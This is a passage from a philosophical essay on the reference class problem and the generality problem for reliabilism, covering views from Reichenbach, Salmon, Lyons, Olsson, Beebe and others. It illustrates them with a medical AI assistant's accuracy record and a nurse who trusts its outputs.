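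She cannot work out from the totals how many of the 15 were right. If all 15 were right, then the other 185 pharmacology answers were 145 right and 40 wrong, and the other 385 answers with a source were 365 right and 20 wrong. If all 15 were wrong, the other pharmacology answers were 160 right and 25 wrong, and the other answers with a source were 380 right and 5 wrong. Both possibilities fit the table, and so does every number in between. Either extreme is also easy to explain. The assistant may get drug questions wrong when it answers from memory and right when it looks them up. Or it may cite sources about drugs only when the question is obscure, and then misread them.

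As Thorn notes, two rates strictly between 0% and 100% put no limit on the rate in the overlap. The counts can limit it if the overlap is large enough. Only 20 answers with a source were wrong, so if 60 answers belonged to both classes, at least 40 of them must have been right. If 134 belonged to both, the rate there would be at least 85%, and she could trust the new answer without looking at any of them. If only 15 did, she would learn nothing about the rate from the counts.

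Kyburg's system doesn't settle this case either. The rates conflict and neither class is more specific, so it returns the interval from 0 to 1, which means that the probability could be anything. Bacchus and colleagues illustrate this with Fred, who has high cholesterol. If 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, his risk is 15%. His doctor then learns that he is also a heavy smoker and that 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. She has no figures for heavy smokers with high cholesterol, so she must now say that his risk lies between 0% and 100%, even though she knows more about him than before. That interval accurately reflects what the frequencies establish, and the user of the medical assistant can respond to it by checking the answer, but Fred's doctor may have to decide on a treatment without any comparable way of checking.

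Such conflicts are common in medicine, even where data are plentiful. Stern describes a study in which Lemeshow and colleagues compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using 11,320 patients. The models were about equally accurate overall, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But the two predictions differed by more than 20 points for 19.8% of the patients, and by between 10 and 20 points for another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common, so each prediction for the same patient was based on a different class of similar people.

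Stern infers that a patient may have no true risk. This does not follow from the figures, because a true risk could exist even if neither model includes enough factors to estimate it. But the figures do show that a good overall record may not settle which model to use for one patient. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, define the individual problem by conflicts of this kind between overlapping reference classes, and treat forecasts about many people at once as a separate problem.

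### Combining the rates

Bacchus and colleagues think it is wrong to give up when the evidence conflicts, since that is when people most need guidance. Their method, random worlds, does not use a reference class. It starts from every possible arrangement of a fixed number of individuals that a given vocabulary can describe. It then removes the arrangements that contradict what the forecaster knows and treats the rest as equally likely. The probability of a claim is the share of the remaining arrangements in which it is true, or more exactly the value that share approaches as the number of individuals grows. For Eric, with no other information, the method gives 80%, as Reichenbach's rule does. When the rates in two classes conflict, it combines them.

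Thorn also combines the rates, but keeps the idea of a reference class. He forms pairs in which the first member comes from one class and the second from the other, and keeps only the pairs whose members are both right or both wrong. The new answer, paired with itself, must be one of these. The assistant's record yields 160 × 380 = 60,800 pairs in which both answers are right and 40 × 20 = 800 in which both are wrong. Of the 61,600 pairs, 98.7% consist of right answers, so the new answer gets a probability of 98.7%. For any two rates *r* and *s*, the formula is

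*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)).

Thorn argues that the class of pairs is more specific than either original class, so the usual preference for specific classes favours it. His formula has some attractive properties, such as combining rates of 60% and 40% into 50%, which seems right when the evidence on each side is equally strong.

The result for the assistant, however, is hard to accept. It is higher than either rate because the formula treats any rate above 50% as evidence that the answer is right. But the assistant is right 90% of the time overall, so its 80% rate in pharmacology is a reason to doubt the answer more than usual. Thorn prefers specific classes and so sets the overall rate aside.

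The user could restore it by assuming instead that an answer's topic and whether it cites a source are independent among the right answers, and also among the wrong ones. The odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 in pharmacology and 19 to 1 with a source. The odds for a pharmacology answer that cites a source are then 4 × 19 / 9, or about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. Both this estimate and Thorn's pass a threshold of 85%, but only Thorn's would pass one of 90%.

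The second assumption looks doubtful too. If it were true, the record should contain about 76 pharmacology answers that cite a source, but it contains 15. The assistant rarely cites a source on this topic, and whatever leads it to cite one may also affect whether it is right. The user can combine the rates into a single number, but that requires an assumption about the overlap that her statistics cannot support. The number may still be better than an empty interval if she must decide at once. If she has time to look up the 15 answers, she should do that first.

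### Whether the problem belongs only to frequencies

The problem arises directly for those who define probability as frequency, because a frequency needs a class by definition. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every other interpretation of probability informative enough to guide people also faces some version of it.

On the classical interpretation, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, a claim's probability is the fraction of equally likely possibilities in which it is true. If the possibilities are that the assistant's answer is right or wrong, the probability that it is right is one half. If they are that it is right, names the wrong drug, or gives the wrong dose, the probability is one third. Someone has to choose how to divide the possibilities, much as a frequentist has to choose a reference class. The random worlds method is open to the same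 objection, because the arrangements it treats as equally likely depend on the vocabulary. Bacchus and colleagues defend the assumption of equal likelihood for finite collections of possibilities, arguing that its well-known paradoxes arise with infinite ones, but the drug example shows that the choice of division also matters in a finite collection.

On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so "this is a pharmacology answer" and "this answer cites a source" support a claim to different degrees. Propensity theories treat probability as a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and Fetzer recommends such a theory as the solution to Reichenbach's difficulties. If the tendency belongs to a repeatable kind of set-up, someone must still specify the kind. A tendency of the complete, unrepeatable situation requires no class, but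 it is unclear how anyone could measure it or why it should guide them.

Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. If they ask only that her beliefs obey the laws of probability, they avoid the problem, but she may then give the new answer a probability of 5% or 95% as she likes. If they also ask her to match her beliefs to observed rates, she needs to know which rates to use. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors read probabilities in individual cases as degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly replies that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should shape the belief. Hájek calls the interpretations that escape the problem "no-theory" theories, because they don't make clear why anyone should be guided by the probabilities they describe.

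A Bayesian, who starts with degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in, can resist part of this. She would say that she has no class to choose because she must use everything she knows, including that the answer is about pharmacology and that it cites a source. This determines which probability she needs. But with no results for the 15 answers, its value depends heavily on her opinions before she saw the record, and the laws of probability alone do not determine those. Hájek's claim holds if a theory of probability ought to constrain such opinions. Someone who thinks the theory need only keep opinions consistent will not consider this lack of constraint a defect.

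Hájek's answer to the metaphysical problem, whether the claim has one true probability, rests on treating conditional probabilities, those of one thing given another, as basic. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of *A* given *B* as P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*), which encourages people to ask for the probability of the assistant's claim in itself. Hájek reverses the order, partly because conditional probabilities can exist where the formula breaks down. If someone tosses a fair coin and throws an infinitely fine dart at a board, the chance of heads given that the dart lands on one exact point is a half. But the chance of hitting that point is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

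Hájek himself holds that this dissolves the metaphysical problem but not the epistemological one. The user needs the probability that the new answer is right given that it has both features, and treating conditional probabilities as fundamental does not provide that number.

### What reliabilists can borrow from forecasters

To solve the generality problem, a process reliabilist needs a fact that makes a belief justified, whether or not anyone is aware of that fact. A forecaster facing the reference class problem needs a number she can use with the evidence she has, and that number may be somewhat wrong without doing much harm.

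Reichenbach's rule depends on what the forecaster knows, which makes it suitable for forecasting but not for reliabilism. Under such a rule, Smith's belief that there is a maple near the house might stop being justified because a botanist published figures on how often people misidentify maples in June, although nothing about Smith, her eyesight or the tree had changed. Reliabilists could drop the requirement for statistics and always take the narrowest class, but they would then face Feldman's Single Case Problem again.

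Kyburg's intervals and the formulas for combining rates are ways of handling missing data, so they do not transfer to the generality problem either. A combined figure of 98.7% may be a reasonable probability that an answer is correct, but it is not the reliability of any process that produced the answer. Hájek's answer to the metaphysical problem would make Smith's belief justified relative to one process type and unjustified relative to another, but Goldman set out to explain why people, without mentioning types, call such beliefs justified.

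Reichenbach's test of irrelevance is more useful to reliabilists, because whether a feature changes a rate is a fact about the world. The test would remove the clean Converse shoes from Beddor's list of descriptions of Smith's process, just as it removes a man's initials from the calculation of his life expectancy. A ban on artificial classes, where someone has used the outcomes to decide what to include, would help both forecasters and reliabilists. It would exclude the class made up of the 40 wrong answers and the new one, as well as Feldman's type "process that leads to a true belief". But the ban would not be enough for reliabilists, because Jones's numerological way of recognising elms is perfectly reliable under a description that mentions only the pattern on the leaf and his reasoning about it.

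Reichenbach's remedy for overlapping classes was to collect more data, but this helps only the forecaster. If someone checks the 15 answers and finds that 14 were right, the user has a rough estimate of how likely the new one is to be right and can decide what to do. A reliabilist who knew the exact success rate of every process type would still have to say which rate makes Smith's belief justified.

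## Choosing the class by the believer's thinking or the judge's context

In most proposed solutions to the generality problem, the relevant process type depends on the mind of either the believer or the person judging the belief. These solutions are easiest to compare using a case in which the believer does very little thinking.

Suppose a hospital sets up the medical assistant to read each patient's file and show a nurse one line, either "treatment safe" or "treatment unsafe". She does not see the file, and she believes every line she reads. The assistant's record is the same as before. This morning she reads "treatment safe" twice. The first patient takes a common antibiotic, and the second takes a combination of drugs that might produce a rare interaction. If the relevant class contains all the assistant's lines, both her beliefs have a rate of 90%. If it contains only lines about rare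 interactions, her belief about the second patient has a rate of 55%.

### Content and evidence

Under Juan Comesaña's 2006 rule, if a person believes that *p* on the basis of evidence *E*, the relevant type is believing that *p* on the basis of *E*, and her belief is justified if that type is reliable. In Smith's case, the type is believing that there is a maple nearby on the basis of a certain visual experience. The window pane and the clean Converse shoes are not part of the type because her belief is not based on them.

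Conee and Feldman required a solution to stay true to the spirit of reliabilism, and "evidence" may sound like a term from a rival theory. Comesaña replies that every theory of justification must explain what it is to base a belief on evidence. An evidentialist, for example, must distinguish a juror who convicts because of the fingerprints from one who knows about the fingerprints but convicts because he dislikes the defendant. The rule also requires only identifying the evidence, not judging how good it is. The type's rate of true beliefs then settles whether the belief is justified.

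For both patients, the nurse believes that the treatment is safe because she read "treatment safe" on the screen. The rule divides the assistant's record into beliefs that a treatment is safe and beliefs that it is unsafe, since these differ in content. If 552 of 600 "safe" lines and 348 of 400 "unsafe" lines were right, the two types have rates of 92% and 87%. But the difficulty of the file doesn't affect which type a belief belongs to, so the nurse's beliefs about the antibiotic and the rare interaction both get 92%. On a stricter reading, beliefs about different patients differ in content. That would separate her two beliefs, but each type would have very few members, and the Single Case Problem would return.

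Comesaña's rule does worse with general facts. Suppose the assistant's line states that the new drug strengthens a certain blood thinner. If this is true, it is true whenever anyone believes it, so believing it is perfectly reliable whatever the evidence. Matheson makes this objection using the law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Under the rule, a person who believed the law because of a dream would be as well justified as a physicist. Goldman's maximally specific types had the same fault with mathematical truths.

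Jeffrey Tolly develops a version of the view that avoids this result, though his account concerns knowledge rather than justification. He requires a process to be reliable under several types at once. The narrowest type covers only the exact content and evidence, and each wider type adds similar contents that someone might believe on similar evidence. In one of his examples, a person recognises a single shade of red perfectly but misperceives every other colour. When she judges that a barn is that shade of red, her process is reliable under the narrow type but unreliable under the wider ones, so she doesn't know that the barn is that shade. The dreamer lacks knowledge for the same reason, since most of what people might come to believe about physics through dreams is false.

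Tolly leaves open how to measure similarity and how far to widen the types. He suggests that the speaker's context might settle this, or that similarity might be a basic notion that can't be analyzed further. But no measure of similarity between contents and evidence would help with the nurse, because her two beliefs match in both, so any type that includes one includes the other.

Her workplace could affect her rate. In another of Tolly's examples, Jim is good at recognising a shade of orange but hopeless with violet. On a planet where 80% of things are violet, he doesn't know that an orange thing is orange, because most of the colour judgements he could easily have made there would have been wrong. Similarly, if the nurse moved to a ward where most patients take unusual drugs, her rate would fall for every line she read there, even one about a common antibiotic.

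### Algorithms and parameters

Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, objects that Comesaña ignores how a person gets from the evidence to the belief. In a well-known case, Henry looks at a real barn in a district full of barn facades. Most epistemologists think he is justified in believing it is a barn, even though he doesn't know it is. Yet most things in that district that look like barns are facades, so believing that something is a barn on that evidence is unreliable there. Lyons points out that Henry uses the same visual process to recognise silos, tractors and sheds, and that the facades hardly lower its overall reliability.

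Lyons therefore starts with the algorithm, the step-by-step procedure by which the mind turns inputs into outputs. A person can read a word aloud by looking it up in a mental dictionary or by converting its letters into sounds, and psychologists treat these as different processes even when the result is the same. They also think people recognise faces by a different process from other objects, but nobody thinks people recognise ukuleles by a different process from candles.

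An algorithm alone is too broad a type, because a person can run the same algorithm drunk or sober. Lyons adds parameters, which are psychological variables that systematically affect processing, such as attention, mood and the contrast of the image on the retina. A variable counts as a parameter only if psychological laws describe its effects. Two process tokens belong to the same type if and only if they share the complete algorithm and all parameter values.

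This lets Lyons answer Conee and Feldman's objection to Alston, that Smith exercises both a narrow disposition about one leaf shape and a wide one about leaves in general. Lyons asks whether brain damage could remove one ability and leave the other. If nothing could destroy a person's ability to recognise dogs without also destroying her ability to recognise cats, both abilities use the same algorithm. By this test, Smith almost certainly has no separate algorithm for maples.

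The rule also separates Smith, who recognizes elms by sight, from Jones, the numerologist who identifies them by counting notches, because visual recognition and Jones's arithmetic are different algorithms. A difference in content alone doesn't create a new type, so Jones's type includes any false conclusions he would reach about oaks and birches by the same sort of arithmetic.

Lyons gives the example of an uncle who believes a television channel's claim that immigrants are planning to destroy America. The uncle's process type is hearing, understanding language and accepting testimony, rather than "watching that channel". Its parameters include how well the claim fits his other beliefs and how fond he is of the channel. Likewise, the nurse reads a line, understands it and accepts it, with a certain degree of attention and trust. All of this can be exactly the same for both patients. The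 rarity of the interaction affects the assistant's chance of being right, but not the nurse's thinking.

Her type may be even broader than the class of all the assistant's lines. If she reads a colleague's notes with the same attention and trust, the beliefs she forms from them belong to the same type. A very careful colleague would then raise the rate that determines whether her beliefs about the assistant's lines are justified.

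Lyons accepts verdicts of this kind. He imagines a birdwatcher who uses one algorithm for all birds but, without realising it, identifies some species much more reliably than others. He holds that her beliefs are all equally justified, just as a person who "multiplies" by adding is no better justified in believing that 2 × 2 is 4 than in believing his wrong answers. Michael Bishop and Klemens Kappel have told him that they disagree about the birds. Lyons adds that differences in reliability usually come with a difference in parameters. Someone might check seven features to identify a blue jay but only two to identify a crow, so the two beliefs would belong to different types.

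His reply works better for the birdwatcher than for the nurse. The birdwatcher's strengths and weaknesses are part of how she tells birds apart, so the average at least describes her method. In the nurse's case, almost everything that makes one line more trustworthy than another happens inside the assistant.

Sanford Goldberg has suggested that a process can extend beyond one person, and Lyons leaves this open. If the nurse's process included the assistant's computation, the assistant's lines would fall into two types if it looked up some answers and produced others from memory, because it would be using two algorithms, like a reader with two ways of pronouncing a word. But if it performed the same steps on both patients' files, the lines would still be of one type unless something inside the assistant counted as a parameter. Lyons defines parameters by psychological laws, and no such law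 concerns rare drug interactions.

Other verdicts are harder to accept. Suppose a person judges an argument valid whenever she fails, after a moment's thought, to imagine a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. She will accept most instances of modus ponens this way, and occasionally an instance of the fallacy of inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q". Under Lyons's rule, both conclusions are equally justified. A related result is that some beliefs formed in hallucination are unjustified, although the experience is just like ordinary perception. Lyons admits that this result appalled him at first and that he considered abandoning the theory over it, but he now defends both verdicts. Right or wrong, they are good evidence that he did not choose his types to fit the answers he wanted.

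### Types on which people agree

Ordinary people judge whether beliefs are justified without knowing anything about the mind's algorithms. In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, Olsson (2016) looks instead at how they classify events. He draws on a finding by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues that people usually call a kitchen chair a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". "Furniture" conveys almost nothing about the object, and "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair". The preferred word is the broadest one that still conveys a cluster of useful information. Olsson expects people to prefer "seeing" to both "perceiving" and "seeing clearly" for the same reason.

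Olsson proposed an experiment to test whether such agreement supports reliabilism. Two groups would watch about 20 film clips in which someone comes to believe something. One group would say whether each person's belief was justified, and the other would say whether the person had acquired it reliably. On his reading, Conee and Feldman predict that the second group will disagree widely, since nobody has told its members which process type to consider.

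Jönsson (2013), in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence*, reports three experiments. In two of them, participants named belief-forming processes in their own words and tended to choose the same words. According to Olsson, agreement reached 100% for some examples. The third experiment found a very strong correlation between judgements about the reliability of these commonly named processes and judgements about whether the resulting beliefs were justified or amounted to knowledge. Jönsson designed the study so that the order of the examples could not explain the results.

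The agreement on names is strong evidence against the prediction of widespread disagreement, at least for everyday cases. The correlation is harder to interpret because people may call a process reliable after they have already decided that the belief is justified, the order of reasoning Feldman suspected in 1985. Putting the two questions to separate groups would stop participants from adjusting one answer to match the other, but those asked about reliability could still decide first whether the belief is justified.

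Jönsson, in *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, finds that people converge on these verbs much as they converge on "chair", although the verbs do not form neat hierarchies like the one from furniture down to kitchen chairs. He concludes that the results partly support Olsson's proposal but cast doubt on the style of explanation that Olsson took from Rosch to account for this convergence.

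Goldman raised a different objection in correspondence with Olsson. In his example, John sees Susan, but something partly blocks his view. Seeing is generally reliable, while seeing a partly hidden person is not. If only Susan's body is hidden, John's process also belongs to a third type, seeing a partly hidden person whose face is in full view, which is reliable. Olsson's amended rule starts with whether the most specific category under discussion is reliable. The relevant type is then the broadest category that contains the process and has the same status, reliable or unreliable. So if Susan's face is visible, the type is seeing, and if it is hidden, the type is seeing a partly hidden person.

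Lyons objects that this rule allows the most specific category to contain just the one process, which would bring back the Single Case Problem. Olsson answers that people in a real conversation soon stop inventing finer categories. But the verdict can still depend on where they stop, as the original four classes show. If a pharmacist treats rare interactions of the new drug as a category of its own, its rate is 100%, based on only two checked answers. The broadest category that also passes the 85% threshold is all medical answers, so the belief is justified. If she stops at rare interactions, the rate is 55%. The broadest category that also fails is pharmacology, so the belief is unjustified.

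Someone watching the nurse would probably say, for both patients, that she had read it on the screen. Lyons notes that people usually classify processes very coarsely, as seeing, hearing, remembering or having a hunch. They sometimes use finer categories, but they would need a reason to do so here, and they could not find one by watching her.

Comesaña, Lyons and Olsson thus all assign the nurse's two beliefs to the same type, because each looks at what she does, and she does the same thing both times. This is defensible as an assessment of her, but it gives her poor guidance about whether to act. Of the lines about rare interactions, 45% were wrong, and reading the line in her usual way does not make the second patient any safer.

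### The context of the person judging

One version of Jönsson's proposal already makes justification relative to an observer. How justified a belief is, relative to an observer, depends on how reliable the observer estimates the process to be. The relevant type is the one the observer actually uses to think about the process, or would be disposed to use. An observer who greatly overrates the assistant would then be correct, relative to himself, in calling the nurse's beliefs highly justified.

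Mark Heller lets the speaker's context select the type. According to Olsson, he thinks it unreasonable to demand a fixed rule. *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Baker-Hytch 2018) attributes the contextual approach to both Heller and John Greco. On their view, the conversation determines both how wide the type is and the range of circumstances over which to measure its success.

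Suppose a hospital manager is discussing whether to renew the assistant's contract. The natural class for her is all the assistant's lines, so she speaks truly if she says that the nurse's belief about the second patient is justified. A pharmacist reviewing rare interactions speaks truly if he denies it. They don't contradict each other, just as someone who says "it's raining" in Bergen doesn't contradict someone who says "it isn't raining" in Cairo. Heller's approach can therefore distinguish the nurse's two beliefs, but only for a judge who knows something about the files. The nurse has only the line in front of her, so in her own context she has no reason to think of a finer class.

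Conee and Feldman objected that most conversations do not pick out any type. Olsson argues that they wrongly assume a type can stand out only if someone mentions it. Research on how people classify events suggests otherwise. A single event might count as crossing the street, walking to school or getting an education, and people are more likely to think of it as walking to school, because they favour categories of medium duration. This shows that a context can make one type prominent without anyone mentioning it, but not that every context does so, which Goldman doubts, as Conee and Feldman do.

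Baker-Hytch argues that for some beliefs there is no suitable type to choose. His fictional historian, Richard, infers from two chronicles, a pamphlet and some coins and pottery that King Alberich freed the Mythrian slaves. The evidence is good and the conclusion is true. But an assassin's crossbow bolt once missed Alberich's head by millimetres. Had it hit him, he would have freed nobody, and many slaves would have escaped in a revolt. Richard would then have found different evidence that seemed to support the same conclusion. If the type is as broad as "inferring from historical evidence", possible errors like this one count against him, although he seems to know what Alberich did. If the type includes only inferences from exactly the evidence he had, it has almost no other members.

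Since context also determines the range of circumstances, Heller and Greco could reply that people who discuss Richard's research normally ignore the assassin. That reply gives the right verdict until somebody mentions the crossbow. Richard's belief would then stop counting as reliable, even though his evidence had not changed.

Miracchi (2017), in *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem*, bases the choice on the believer's thinking. According to her C-Typing Thesis, the way a person forms her degree of confidence in a proposition determines the relevant type. Miracchi presents this as an answer to the complaint that reliability is disconnected from people's lives as inquirers, and argues that it also solves Weatherson's problem of overlapping processes and Vogel's problem about Roxanne and her fuel gauge. It might help with Roxanne because anyone who checks a gauge only against its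 own readings will approve it even if it is broken.

The nurse forms the same confidence in every line in the same way, so the C-Typing Thesis also assigns her two beliefs to the same type. A more careful nurse might trust a line less when the patient's medicine bottle has a name on it that she has never seen. She forms her confidence differently, so her beliefs may belong to different types.

A critic can still ask how broadly to describe the way the nurse forms her confidence. She might be trusting a screen, trusting a machine, or trusting this assistant about the safety of treatments. Miracchi could perhaps reply that the nurse's own distinctions determine the type, so features that don't affect her confidence are left out. That would be a principled answer, but it would give the least discriminating users the broadest types.

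### When the user learns that a case is unusual

Now suppose a notice appears beside the second patient's line: "This case is unlike the assistant's test cases." The nurse reads it but still believes the treatment is safe. Most people would say she is no longer justified. Epistemologists call such information a defeater, because it removes justification the belief would otherwise have had. Defeaters seem to be a problem for process reliabilists, because the nurse formed her belief by reading a line from a mostly accurate assistant, just as she did for the first patient, and the notice has not changed the assistant's record.

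Loughrist (2021), in *Defeaters and the Generality Problem*, argues that the problem defeaters pose for reliabilism is a special case of the generality problem. He compares defeaters with bad local conditions, such as a white-out blizzard. A person who trusts her eyes in a blizzard is not justified, even though vision is generally reliable. Any adequate solution to the generality problem must therefore select a narrower type, such as seeing in a blizzard. Loughrist argues that such a solution will also select an unreliable type when the believer has a defeater. Reliabilists would then need no separate theory of defeat.

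In the nurse's case, the new type might be believing the assistant's line despite a notice that the case is unusual. If the hospital later checked 50 lines that carried the notice and found 30 right, the observed rate for this type would be 60%. The verdict would then change for the second patient but not for the first.

Not every solution makes it easy to assign a new type. Comesaña's rule makes it easy if the nurse weighs the notice against the line and bases her belief on both. If she reads the notice but ignores it, her belief is still based on the line alone, and its type still has a rate of 92%. The rule as he states it does not account for evidence that a person has but ignores, which is the usual situation when someone keeps a belief despite a defeater.

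Lyons's account offers more ways to handle this case, because one of its parameters for accepting testimony is how well a claim fits the person's other beliefs. The nurse now believes that the case is unusual, so the line fits her beliefs less well and the parameter has a different value. If she still accepts the line, she does so by a different process type. This requires the notice to affect her processing, and a notice that she saw but did not take in might not. Lyons mostly sets defeat aside, saying that its details are controversial and do not affect his main proposal.

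Under Olsson and Jönsson's approach, the answer depends on whether onlookers would say that the nurse ignored a warning or just that she read it on the screen. Beddor's example of Dina, who ignores the gallery's warning about red lights, suggests the second description. Loughrist treats this as an empirical question and notes that Jönsson has proposed an experiment to test whether people would describe someone as seeing in dim light or simply as seeing. Heller has the least difficulty here, because anyone who discusses the notice already has unusual cases in mind.

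The comparison with the blizzard is weaker than it looks, because snow reduces the information that reaches the eye, whereas the notice doesn't change the line on the screen. The difference matters most when a warning is false. Suppose a software fault attaches the notice to lines at random. About 90% of the lines that carry it will still be right, so believing a line despite the notice is a reliable type, which would make the nurse justified in ignoring the notice. But she doesn't know about the fault, and her situation seems the same to her as it would if the notice were accurate. Most people would still say that she ought to take it seriously.

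Lyons's coarse types avoid this problem. If the relevant type is accepting a claim despite an apparently trustworthy warning, it also covers cases where people dismiss sound warnings from colleagues, labels and alarms, and the resulting beliefs are presumably often false. Lyons sorts beliefs without regard to their content, which put the nurse's two beliefs under the same type before the notice appeared and now gives the right verdict. Loughrist's argument therefore works better with coarse types than with one as narrow as ignoring this particular notice.

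*Reliabilism and Defeat* also defends a conservative solution, on which defeaters show something about which beliefs have similar causal histories. In its example, Bianca takes two measurements and ignores one, and her belief is unjustified whichever she took first. The same seems true of the nurse. A notice she read a minute before the line appeared would matter as much as one she read a minute after, so her process cannot consist only of what happens once the line appears.

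Loughrist also suggests that a process completely insensitive to counter-evidence produces unjustified beliefs even before any counter-evidence appears. If he is right, a nurse who would believe the assistant no matter what anyone told her was not justified in believing it about the antibiotic either, despite the 90% rate. A nurse who believes every line only because nobody has yet given her a reason to doubt it is in a better position, though both nurses have behaved the same way so far.

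Loughrist assumes throughout that a defeater affects a person's justification only if she is aware of it. John Gibbons has argued against this assumption, and Loughrist grants that matters become much more complicated if Gibbons is right. If the hospital's computer department received the notice and forgot to pass it on, the nurse would read and believe the line as usual. Her type would be as coarse as before, and the line about the second patient would be just as likely to be wrong.

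## Choosing the class by statistical relevance

Whether the nurse's second line was right depended on the patient's drugs and on how the assistant handled them. How she read the screen made no difference, and neither did the conversation of anyone judging her. A rule for choosing the class could therefore ignore both and consider only features that change the rate of true claims.

### Salmon's rule

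The philosopher Wesley Salmon based a rule for choosing the reference class for a single event's probability on Reichenbach's test of irrelevance. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) calls a feature statistically relevant to a result within a class if members with that feature have a different rate of the result from the class as a whole. For example, the assistant's rate of true claims is 90% in medical answers but 80% in those about pharmacology, so being about pharmacology is relevant within the class of medical answers.

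A class is homogeneous if no admissible feature is relevant within it, and Salmon's rule is to "choose the broadest homogeneous reference class to which the single event belongs". An insurer estimating whether a 42-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer will survive ten years should narrow the class by his age, occupation and illness. If she also narrowed it by his eye colour, the survival rate would stay the same and she would have fewer cases to estimate it from.

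Salmon meant his rule to improve on Reichenbach's, which gives no clear point at which to stop narrowing the class. Under Salmon's rule, a forecaster stops as soon as the class is homogeneous. Often she can't get that far, and Salmon then lets her use the best class she can identify. For example, she may suspect that something determines which infections respond to penicillin but not know what it is. Or she may know that the exact motion of a coin determines how it lands but have no practical way to measure it.

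The rule also shows what is wrong with the two overlapping classes in the assistant's record, pharmacology at 80% and answers that cite a source at 95%. Suppose these are the true long-run rates. If both classes were homogeneous, the answers in the overlap would have to be right both 80% and 95% of the time, which is impossible, so at least one class must contain a relevant division.

Salmon describes an exception in which two homogeneous classes give different probabilities for the same case. Someone draws balls from an urn forever, and red comes up in three quarters of the even-numbered draws but only one quarter of the prime-numbered draws. Only the second draw belongs to both classes, because two is the only even prime, and a single draw has no long-run rate that could reveal the conflict.

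Without some limit on the features used to divide a class, no class with a rate of true claims between 0% and 100% could be homogeneous. The feature "being one of the false claims" would split any such class into false claims and true ones. Salmon took his limit from Richard von Mises, who allowed people to select part of a sequence only by a method that makes no use of the result in question. If the result is whether a drawn ball is red, "every third draw" and "every draw made with the left hand" meet this condition, but "every draw of a red ball" does not. Salmon also excludes draws of a ball "whose color is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet", which picks out the red balls without using the word "red".

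### Beebe's solution

Beebe (2004), in *The Generality Problem, Statistical Relevance and the Tri-Level Hypothesis*, adapted Salmon's rule to process reliabilism. He first reduces the number of candidate types with an idea from David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. Beebe leaves out the machinery, because physically different systems can run the same process. His condition is that all tokens of a relevant type must

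- solve the same type of information-processing problem,
- use the same procedure to solve it, and
- share the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same set of basic mental capacities.

This excludes "visual process" as a type for Smith's belief about the maple, because people use their eyes to solve many problems by many procedures. But it allows a type that adds "on a Wednesday" to a full description of how Smith recognised the tree, because if every member of a type meets the three conditions, so does every member of any narrower type within it.

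Beebe's second step is to select, from the types that meet the conditions, the broadest homogeneous type to which the token belongs. Good light and a short distance both make Smith's recognition of trees more accurate, so they belong in the description of her type. Wednesday is left out because the day of the week makes no difference to her accuracy. Beebe requires the type to be homogeneous in fact, whether or not anyone knows which features matter. New figures published by a botanist would therefore not change Smith's justification, whereas they would under Reichenbach's rule.

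The proposal seems to solve both problems Feldman described. Narrowing the type whenever doing so changes the rate should separate good beliefs from bad ones, and stopping once further narrowing makes no difference to the rate should keep the type from shrinking to a single case.

### How reliability collapses into truth

Goldman thought Beebe's proposal deserved attention but wondered whether a suitable division always exists. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that the proposal fails even if it does. Beebe had left out Salmon's limit on features, and without that limit any type his rule selects contains only true beliefs or only false ones, apart from exceptions too rare to affect the rate. The proof runs as follows:

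1. Take a token that produced a true belief, and suppose that Beebe's rule selects the type *T* for it.
2. Let *T*⁺ be the part of *T* whose tokens produced true beliefs. All its members are also members of *T*, so they solve the same problem, by the same procedure, with the same architecture.
3. The rate of true beliefs in *T*⁺ is 100%.
4. If the rate in *T* were lower than that, belonging to *T*⁺ would be statistically relevant within *T*, and *T* would not be homogeneous.
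5. But the rule selects only homogeneous types, so the rate in *T* must be 100%.

Applying the same argument to the part of *T* whose tokens produced false beliefs shows that any type the rule selects for a false belief has a rate of 0%. If wishful thinking happens to lead someone to a true belief, the rule counts the process as perfectly reliable, and if a careful observer makes one mistake, it counts the process behind that mistake as perfectly unreliable. These are the same results as in the Single Case Problem, although the types may now have thousands of members.

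The medical assistant's four nested classes show how this happens with ordinary features. The rate changes at each step, from 90% to 80% to 55% to 100%, so none of the three wider classes is homogeneous. The narrowing stops only at the two answers about the new drug, because both were right and dividing them further would leave the rate at 100%. The user then acts on the new answer on the basis of two cases. Of the other 18 answers about rare interactions, nine were right, and further features would keep dividing them until every group was all right or all wrong.

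If truth is an admissible feature, we need to divide the answers only once, into the 900 right ones and the 100 wrong ones. The new answer belongs to the first class if it is right and otherwise to the second.

Requiring the rates to be exactly equal causes a further difficulty in a finite record. Eleven of the 20 answers about rare interactions were right, and no smaller group of those answers can have a rate of exactly 55%. Any feature that only some of the 20 share, even the day of the week, would therefore count as relevant. Salmon and Beebe can reply that they mean long-run rates, but a user who has only the record must then find a way to tell real differences from chance patterns.

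### Ignoring small differences

Dutant and Olsson consider two ways of making the test for relevance less sensitive. The first would be to count a feature only if it moves the rate across the threshold for reliability, since a reliabilist needs to know only whether a process is reliable enough. With a threshold of 85%, being about a rare interaction is no longer relevant within pharmacology, because 55% and 80% are both too low. But "being right" still counts, because it raises the rate from 80% to 100%. It also counts for every other unreliable type that has produced at least one true belief. Similarly, "being wrong" counts for every reliable type that has produced at least one false belief, because it lowers the rate below the threshold. A true belief can then belong only to a reliable type, and a false one only to an unreliable type.

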